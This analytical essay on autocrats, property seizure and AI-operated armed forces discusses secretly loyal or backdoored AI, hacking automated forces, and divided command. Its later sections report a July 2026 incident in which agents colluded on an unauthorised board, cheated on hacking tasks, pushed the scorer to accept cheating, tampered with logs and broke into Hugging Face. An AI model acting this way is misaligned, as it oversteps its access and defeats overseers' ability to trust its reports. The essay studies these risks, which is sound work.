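| Who collects | Total toll | Trips | Collectors' takings | What truckers keep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
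| Two rival forces | 66.7 | 33.3 | 2,222 | 556 |
| One force, same toll for all | 50 | 50 | 2,500 | 1,250 |
| One force that knows each trip's value | Up to 100 | 100 | 5,000 | 0 |

The last row describes a real danger with AI. Officers in Aceh had to guess from a driver's truck and cargo how much he could pay. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to make surveillance much more extensive and accurate. A government that could read every invoice and bank balance would have to guess much less, so it could take nearly all of a trader's gains without stopping the trade. They also suggest that a state run largely by AI might have less crime and petty corruption, so a shopkeeper could be safe from thieves and corrupt policemen while the ruler took most of his profit.

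### Promises that nobody can enforce

If the ruler's force can never desert him and nobody else can defeat it, the chance that a seizure leads to his removal (d) is close to zero. He then keeps his promise to leave property alone only if the revenue and investment he would lose (L) are at least as large as his gain from the seizure (G). In the earlier example, G was 30 and L was 10, so he would seize the property.

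Wealthy families could no longer protect themselves by resisting together. With d at zero, the ruler in the earlier example could rob all ten families, gaining 30 and losing only 10 in revenue.

One reply, based on Olson's argument, is that a secure ruler would prefer taxing property to seizing it. If loyal machines let him expect to rule for thirty years, he would collect 450 from the factory in the earlier example, at 15 a year. Seizing it would bring him only 100, so he would leave it alone. The force that reduces d to zero would also raise L, perhaps by enough to protect most owners.

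That reply depends on the factory needing its owner. Suppose it earns 25 a year before tax under its owner but would earn only 12 under officials who seized it. The ruler does better by taxing the owner 15 a year. But if AI managers could run the factory as well as the owner, the ruler would get the whole 25 by seizing it. Over thirty years he would collect 750 instead of 450, so a long reign would make seizure more tempting. Other owners would probably stop investing after a seizure, and whether that mattered to the ruler would depend on how much he still needed their money.

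A ruler might have little need for his citizens' economic output if AI supplied most of his government's revenue. Kulveit and colleagues compare a government funded by AI's output to a rentier state, which lives on income such as oil revenue and depends less on its citizens. Forethought makes the same comparison and suggests that a government with large revenues from AI companies might lose its economic reason to ensure that citizens prosper. The effect on property therefore depends on whether AI replaces only soldiers or also most workers and managers.

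| Armed force | Who produces most output | d | L | Expected loss from seizure | Choice when G is 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guards who answer to the ruler | People | 0.1 | 10 | 20 | Seizes |
| AI-operated, with a long reign expected | People | 0 | 35 | 35 | Keeps promise |
| AI-operated, with a long reign expected | AI | 0 | 5 | 5 | Seizes |

With these invented values, owners are safer under a loyal AI-operated force than under a human guard only as long as the ruler needs their work and investment. That period might be short, since AI capable of replacing soldiers entirely could probably do many civilian jobs as well.

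The example of oil states only partly supports this reply, since the Saudi Guard took little directly from ordinary owners. A ruler with enormous revenues from AI might likewise ignore a small shop because it would be worth little to him. The shopkeeper would keep his property but have no protection if the ruler's finances or wishes changed.

Large property owners would have more to fear. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect that if wages shrink as a share of income, most income will go to the owners of capital and land, which would make their assets the obvious targets for seizure. Kulveit and colleagues add that AI systems may compete with people for land, energy and raw materials. A farmer could then lose land that suited a power station, even if the ruler had no interest in farming.

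### Whether machines could bind their ruler

AI might also offer owners a new form of protection. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that two countries could verifiably bind their automated militaries to a treaty. They think people or countries might also make irrevocable commitments on their own. A ruler could perhaps use the same technology to build a force that would refuse to seize property without a court order. Unlike the political liberalisation that Myerson considers, such a force would restrain the ruler without giving anyone else the means to remove him.

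But the ruler would have to give up some of the exclusive loyalty to him that made the force attractive. He would gain if the promise brought in more investment than he could ever seize, but he would have little reason to make it if AI already produced most of what he wanted. Owners would also have to be able to check that he had kept no way to change the instructions, because otherwise they would be relying on his word alone.

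### Former guards and the ruling faction

The guards would lose their privileges and the threat that had protected them. Holding a seized estate had given a commander a reason to defend the ruler. Once the ruler no longer needed that defense, he could take the estate back at little risk. The family that owned it before might recover it, but only if the ruler chose to return it. Ordinary soldiers would lose their wages, though most had few privileges to begin with.

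Neighbours would probably be glad to see the end of a militia that extorts money from them, provided someone disarmed it. A ruler with a strong AI-operated force could disarm a militia more easily than Haiti's provisional government could in 1986. If he tried before the force was ready, the militia might fight, and property owners could lose far more in a war like Sudan's than they had paid in tolls.

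The ruling faction's other members could lose the most, because they are rich and the ruler would no longer need their support. In Boix and Svolik's model, an ally needs a larger offer to rebel when the rebellion needs more allies to succeed. If all the allies could not defeat the machines, no offer would be enough. A governing council could still discover that the ruler had cheated a member, but it could not punish the ruler. Members might keep their fortunes if the ruler liked them or found them useful, much as Asad's favourites kept their import licences.

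The ruler's allies can foresee this. While he is still building the force, he needs ministers to fund it, generals to accept it and engineers to make it work, so his allies have the most power to refuse him before it is finished.

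## The case that AI-operated forces would still have to be balanced

An AI-operated force still needs people to update its software, give it orders and keep intruders out after it is built, and the people who built it may know ways around its controls. Any of them could turn it against the ruler. A plotter who controlled the software would not have to win soldiers over or persuade them to stay in barracks, as a plotter in a human army must. The obedience that let the ruler dismiss his guards would also make the machines just as useful to whoever replaced him. Sultans ran a similar risk with their slave soldiers.

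On this view, AI-operated forces reduce the number of people who could betray the ruler from thousands, who could each do him little harm, to a few, any of whom could overthrow him. He would need to set those few against one another, as earlier rulers did with their generals.

### Loyalties that nobody can see

Forethought likens a secretly loyal AI system to a human spy, because it would seem to serve its owner while working for someone else. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar think the leaders of AI companies are the most likely to plant a secret loyalty, though an official, a senior employee or a foreign government might also do it.

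In one scenario, an army acquires weapons designed or operated by AI that is secretly loyal to the head of an AI company. He first replaces most of his engineers with AI systems that openly obey him. He orders those systems to make the next generation secretly loyal to him, and each generation passes that loyalty to its successor. Eventually one of them designs or operates the army's weapons. The army may test those weapons thoroughly before it buys them, but by then the systems that built them have been secretly loyal to him for years and can put great effort into passing the tests.

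Hafez al-Asad could see his brother's brigades in Damascus and had time to act against them. A secret loyalty in AI-operated forces might give no sign until its beneficiary gave the order. The machines would not have to meet to agree on a plan, so informers would have less to discover.

Such loyalties are probably beyond today's technology. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, distinguish them from simpler backdoors, which make a model misbehave when it meets a particular cue. They think backdoors are already feasible, but that current models lack the awareness and independence to scheme for someone across many different situations. They expect this could change soon.

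A backdoor might be enough for a coup, however. One of Banerjee and Aarne's examples is a military system that avoids attacking targets with a certain visual marking. If the plotters' vehicles carried that marking, the ruler's machines would not attack them as they drove up to the palace. Coups often succeed because most of the army does nothing, and a force with this flaw would also do nothing during the coup.

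### Breaking into the force

An outsider could also seize the machines by hacking them. Forethought points out that armed forces are already vulnerable to cyberattacks, but that today's weapons are not autonomous or numerous enough for a hacker to stage a coup with them. If a force were fully automated, a hacker could disable some machines and take control of others. He would not need to capture them all if the rest could not interfere.

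Davidson and his co-authors give two reasons to take seriously the possibility of hacking thousands of weapons at once, though it sounds implausible if each type has different software. A small group might have far better AI for hacking than anyone else. And if one company's AI designed most of the weapons in a hurry, it may have reused the same software in many of them, so a few flaws would make most of the weapons vulnerable.

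A hacker could also deceive the officers without tampering with the weapons. In one of Forethought's scenarios, most of a country's officers rely on the same AI adviser, and plotters hack it to tell them all that the coup already has the army's support. The plotters Singh describes spread that claim by seizing a broadcasting station, so everyone could hear it and judge it together. Loyal commanders would find it harder to contradict advice that each officer receives privately from a system he trusts. This danger is greatest during partial automation, when machines advise the officers but people still decide whom to obey.

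A ruler could also lose power without any attack. Niu (2026) uses "chancellorization", a term drawn from the history of Imperial China, for a process in which a sovereign keeps his formal authority while the real ability to govern passes to an intermediary he cannot check. A ruler who gets all his information about the country from an AI system that someone else maintains may still sign the orders long after he has stopped deciding what they are.

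### Several suppliers and divided command

Davidson and his co-authors advise governments to buy autonomous weapons from several suppliers, so that no single supplier can subvert enough of them for a coup. They say the AI that designs and pilots the weapons should also come from several companies. If three manufacturers all used one company's AI, any loyalty that company had hidden in it would end up in all three manufacturers' weapons.

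They suggest two ways of dividing command. Each junior officer could control a small group of machines, so a general could assemble a large force only through human subordinates. Or a large group of machines could act together, but only on orders that several people had approved, with more approvals for bigger changes of objective. They also want a remote off-switch that works even if the AI has been corrupted.

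Having several suppliers would also help with inspection. If one project is far ahead of the rest, outsiders may not know enough to find a hidden loyalty in its AI systems, and its own audits may rely on the systems under suspicion. Companies of similar ability could check one another's work, and their systems could monitor each other in use.

This is counterbalancing with companies and software in place of guard divisions. Forethought cites De Bruin's book on counterbalancing and thanks her for comments. But Forethought aims to protect constitutional government from a leader who wants to overturn it. Davidson and his co-authors wrote their recommendations for democracies, though they think many of the principles apply more widely.

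A ruling faction could adopt only the safeguards that protect its members from one another. It would want separate suppliers and a requirement that several members approve each order. It would not want courts that could veto an order, or the proposed ban on autonomous weapons firing on a country's own citizens. Measures designed to prevent a seizure of power could then help a group that had already seized it stay together.

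The off-switch that protects a country from its robots would also need guarding, because whoever holds it can shut down the country's defence. Suppose a plotter has one loyal human battalion, which the machines could easily defeat. If he gets hold of the switch, he can shut the machines down and win with the battalion.

### Why copies make poor counterweights

Human guards resist a coup because they would lose if the plotters won. Two robot divisions that run copies of the same model would have no such reason to oppose each other unless someone gave them different instructions. A ruler could tell one division to obey his defence minister and the other to obey his interior minister. That might protect him from either minister, but not from the engineer who built the model, because anything the engineer hid in it would be in both divisions.

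Suppose a ruler has three equal AI-operated forces and a plotter needs two of them to take power. The chance that someone has subverted any given force is about 10 per cent. If the forces run on copies of one model, they share every flaw, and the risk of a coup is also 10 per cent. If they are completely independent, the risk falls to 2.8 per cent. The middle row below assumes a 5 per cent chance that a flaw in a shared component gives the plotter all three forces. If that does not happen, the plotter has a separate 5 per cent chance of gaining each force.

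| Relation between the three forces | Chance of losing at least one | Chance of losing at least two |
|---|---|---|
| Copies of one model | 10% | 10% |
| Different models with a shared component | 18.5% | 5.7% |
| Completely independent | 27.1% | 2.8% |

A modest amount of sharing between suppliers removes much of the benefit of using separate ones. Suppliers that look separate may have reused the same code or bought the same parts, and a ruler might find this hard to detect.

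Independence also has a drawback, which the middle column shows. With three separate suppliers, it is more likely that at least one has been compromised, and the machines it supplied could fight the other two forces. Independent AI forces could therefore turn a coup attempt into a civil war, as human counterweights sometimes do. They would also duplicate costs and might work together badly at the front, so the ruler would give up some of the military strength he expected from a single automated force.

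### Three members and one force

A ruling faction has to decide who can give orders to an AI-operated force. Suppose the faction has three members, A, B and C, who own 100 each. If any one of them can command the force alone, he can take the other 200. They might require two members to approve every order, but then A and B can take C's 100 and finish with 150 each.

C may try to prevent this by offering B all of A's 100 to join him instead. B would then have 200 and C would keep what he started with. But A can make B the same offer at C's expense, and A and C could also agree to rob B. Nobody's property is safe while any pair can make such a bargain.

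A robbery could end the bargaining, because if A and B remove C from command when they take his money, neither of the two remaining members can use the force without the other. Each would then be safe from his partner, which makes it more tempting to strike first.

Requiring all three to agree makes each member safe from the other two, because nobody will authorise the seizure of his own property. But it also lets any member block the defence of all three. Suppose an invader would take everything but secretly promises C that he can keep his 100. C then loses nothing by refusing to approve the defence. A and B would lose 200 between them, so they might pay C a large part of that to consent.

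A member can also block the defence by accident. If each of the three members has a 95 per cent chance of being alive, free and reachable when an attack comes, all three will be available only about 86 per cent of the time.

| Approvals needed | Who can be robbed | Can one member block the defence? | Chance that enough members can be reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | Anyone | No | 99.99% |
| Two | Any member, by the other two | No | 99.3% |
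| Three | Nobody in the faction | Yes | 85.7% |

The faction could require one member's approval to resist an invasion but all three members' approval to act against a member. But a member who wanted to rob another could accuse him of working for the invader and call the arrest an act of defence, so someone would have to decide which kind of order it was. If the machines decide, they need instructions for disputed cases, which Forethought considers very hard to write even when the aim is simply to follow the law. If a committee decides, it gains much of the power that the rule was meant to divide.

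Giving each member a separate force of equal size does not solve the problem by itself, since two forces can attack the third. It would work if defence were so much easier than attack that one force could hold off two. Each member could then protect his 100 without anyone's permission. It is unknown whether autonomous weapons will favour the defender that much.

None of these rules protects people outside the faction. If the faction's three members seize an outsider's factory worth 30 to them and divide it equally, each gains 10. Nobody with a vote loses unless the seizure costs the faction more in lost taxes and investment than the factory is worth.

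### What AI agents did in July 2026

The best recent evidence on whether separate AI systems stay separate comes from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. In July 2026 agents there broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Wijk and Cotra of METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating. They reported their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

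They found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. Some 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI had been testing the agents' hacking skills on a set of tasks called ExploitGym. Greenblatt (2026) writes in a shorter summary, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, that the agents found a way to cheat on every task within four hours. They then worked together for days to get the scoring system to accept the cheating, and tried to tamper with logs.

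According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), one unreleased research model running with reduced safeguards was responsible for most of the activity, although the tests involved several models. This supports the worry about copies acting together, since keeping them in separate environments did not prevent it.

But about 500 of the agents did not join the attack. A reader's comment under *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning*, the version of the report on the forum LessWrong, quotes one agent that judged another's actions malicious and decided not to take part. Copies in different situations can evidently behave differently. However, a counterweight has to do more than abstain, since a guard division that stays in barracks during a coup is of little use to the ruler.

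Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and leaving their test environments. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, the behaviour had emerged more than two months before the breach, and the company called it as much a failure of alignment (the match between what a system does and what its makers intend) as of security. The outside investigators could say little about how it began because OpenAI had asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July (Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026)).

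OpenAI says the agents also compromised parts of its own research infrastructure, and Axios reports that they accessed third-party environments besides Hugging Face's. A ruler would have to worry about the computers that run his force as well as the machines in the field.

These events are only indirect evidence about weapons. The agents in July were software with no machines to command. OpenAI had set them hacking tasks and reduced their safeguards, which encouraged some of the behaviour that followed. The agents seem to have been trying to get a better score, and nothing suggests that they were secretly working for anyone. A missile that searches for one type of tank has no comparable ability to plan or to communicate with other missiles.

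The force that Davidson and his co-authors imagine would instead need general-purpose AI that could plan, adapt and direct many machines at once. The agents used these same abilities in July. The incident is therefore weak evidence about the weapons of 2026 but better evidence about a fully automated army, on which a ruler's life would depend. It gives the ruler reason to doubt that separate sets of copies would stay separate, or that the builder would notice in time if they did not.

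### Rulers who still depend on people

Existing autocracies are a long way from having an AI-operated army. *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem* (Lian 2026) argues that AI has given autocrats unprecedented powers of surveillance, but that people still have to act on what it reveals. Those who make the arrests can shirk, defect or disobey.

Iran's government used AI surveillance but still needed armed men who were willing to shoot. It installed AI-driven street cameras to detect women who broke the dress code, and many women went on breaking it. The cameras also did not stop millions of people from joining protests in every province in January 2026. Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, attribute the regime's survival to live ammunition and foreign Shia militias, with a death toll that may have exceeded 30,000.

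China has much more advanced surveillance, but the Communist Party's control also rests on a dense network of neighbourhood committees, local officials and police stations, as Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues (2026) observe in *AI is neither the autocrat’s silver bullet nor democracy’s death sentence*. Recorded incidents of dissent have continued to rise.

These cases show that surveillance cannot replace enforcers. They leave open whether robots could, because neither government had robots capable of clearing a street. Until such machines exist, a ruler who uses AI to watch his people must still keep his guards loyal, and he may need to watch the guards too.

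China's armed forces also say publicly that people will stay in command. Lim (2026), in *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, searched the People's Liberation Army Daily, the official newspaper of the body that runs the Chinese military. The number of articles saying that human commanders keep final authority over AI-enabled operations rose from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025. Their usual reason is that only a human can bear responsibility for war.

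Most of that increase probably reflects the newspaper's growing interest in the subject, since its articles on AI and command roughly tripled over the same years. The numbers show that the official position has survived the enthusiasm for AI, but perhaps little else. Lim also cautions that one cannot tell from an official newspaper what officers privately believe. Officers have their own interest in the argument, which defends their standing against both machines and politicians.

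Xi Jinping, China's leader, has removed many of the commanders whom the newspaper calls irreplaceable. Five of the six men he appointed to the Central Military Commission in 2022 were gone by January 2026. Lim cites research on military purchasing that suggests China's leaders may want AI to make up for an officer corps they regard as weak and do not fully trust.

Lim doubts that this will work, because some of the AI depends on officers' own reports. An officer who has watched his superiors disappear may claim that his unit is ready when it is not, and a system that advises on war plans will treat the claim as fact. A ruler who replaces his colonels with machines may therefore still get false information about his own troops. Systems that rely on sensors, such as those that track submarines, are less affected. A fully automated army would have fewer frightened officers filing false reports,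 but Xi would have to rely on them until it was ready.

### Whether audits and security could be enough

A ruler might reply that he can check the machines far more thoroughly than he can check a general, because experts can examine a model and its training data but nobody can read a general's mind. Forethought recommends taking a digital fingerprint of a finished model and storing copies in several secure places. If the model's fingerprint later differs from the stored copies, someone has altered the model.

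A fingerprint cannot reveal a loyalty that someone planted before the model was finished, so he would also need audits. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) found that such audits can miss a loyalty planted in a small model. Detection and concealment may both improve, and Forethought does not claim to know which will improve faster.

Banerjee and Aarne recommend several layers of defence, so that one can catch what another misses. These include securing the computers used to build a model, checking its training data, examining the finished model and monitoring it in use. They consider all four badly underdeveloped and doubt that companies will invest enough in them without government help. A ruler has a stronger motive to invest than a company does, since he could lose his life if the defences failed.

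OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* maintains that the safeguards on its public products would have flagged the July incident as unsafe. This is encouraging if true, but the company is judging its own safeguards, and the model that led the attack was running without some of them. A ruler could make the same mistake by exempting his most capable system from checks that slowed it down.

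The records auditors read may also be unreliable. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, 7 per cent of the transcripts the investigators examined were spoofed. A ruler would need logs that the machines could not alter, and people he trusted to read them.

### A smaller staff to watch

Those people would be far fewer than the soldiers of an army, which may be the best reply to the case for rival forces. Anastasopoulos and Lian explain why screening a whole population for enemies works badly. If ten people in a million are real threats and a test is 99 per cent accurate, it will flag nearly all of them along with roughly 10,000 innocent people. The police cannot investigate everyone flagged without causing great resentment.

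The same test would work much better on a technical staff of 500 with one traitor. It would probably flag the traitor and about five innocent colleagues, and the ruler could have all six investigated within days. He could also house the staff in one place, record their work and choose them from families he knew.

But each member of a staff this small can do more damage. If the test misses the traitor, as it would one time in a hundred, he may be able to hand the whole force to someone else. Engineers who know how the monitoring works could learn to avoid it. The ruler might need a second team, from a different company or community, to watch the first. Iraq's leaders did much the same with their security agencies after Nazim Kzar's attempted coup in 1973.

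### Whether the technicians would collect rents

The effect on property depends partly on what this staff would cost. The earlier condition for an army's loyalty, w ≥ pV − (1 − p)F, applies to engineers too. Suppose ten engineers maintain the force, the prize V is 200, a plot's chance of success p is 0.3, and the punishment F for each failed plotter is 20. Each engineer could earn 2 in another job, so any pay above 2 is rent.

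If a single engineer could redirect the force, the ruler would have to pay him 60 − 14 = 46 to keep him loyal. The same would be true of all ten engineers, so the ruler would have to pay 460 in total, ten times what the undivided human army cost him. If a plot needs several engineers, they share the prize, so each has less to gain.

| Engineers needed for a plot | Each plotter's share of the prize | Pay that keeps an engineer loyal | Total rent for ten engineers |
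|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 46 | 440 |
| 2 | 100 | 16 | 140 |
| 4 | 50 | 1 | 0 |

If a plot needs four engineers, an ordinary salary is enough to keep them loyal. A small staff is therefore cheap only if the ruler divides control among its members. Forethought proposes dividing control for other reasons, with separate teams for different stages of development and several reviewers for every piece of code. The figures assume that a larger plot is no more likely to fail than a smaller one. In practice, a larger plot would be easier to discover, which strengthens the result unless the engineers are such close friends that they trust one another completely.

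The ruler may also want his engineers to resist when someone else attacks the force. The guard in the earlier example had to risk its life, so its privileges had to be worth 20. An engineer working at a desk risks much less by stopping an intruder. If the burden of resisting is 1 instead of 10, and resisting has an even chance of saving the ruler, the engineer needs to have only 2 at stake in the ruler's survival. A good salary could be enough, even if a successor would probably keep him on. But plotters could threaten to punish any engineer who resisted, and the ruler would then have to offer more.

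So the technicians would probably collect less in total than an army and its guards, as long as none of them could act alone. But the companies that employ them could be much more expensive. A ruler who wants three independent suppliers has to keep three in business, even though one might have made all the machines for less. If he doubts their loyalty, he may also reward them with monopolies that a successor would cancel, as earlier rulers rewarded their guards. For example, he could give one company the country's telephone network and another its electronic payments. The shopkeeper who no longer paid a militia at the roadblock would pay the suppliers through his telephone bill and a fee on every sale.
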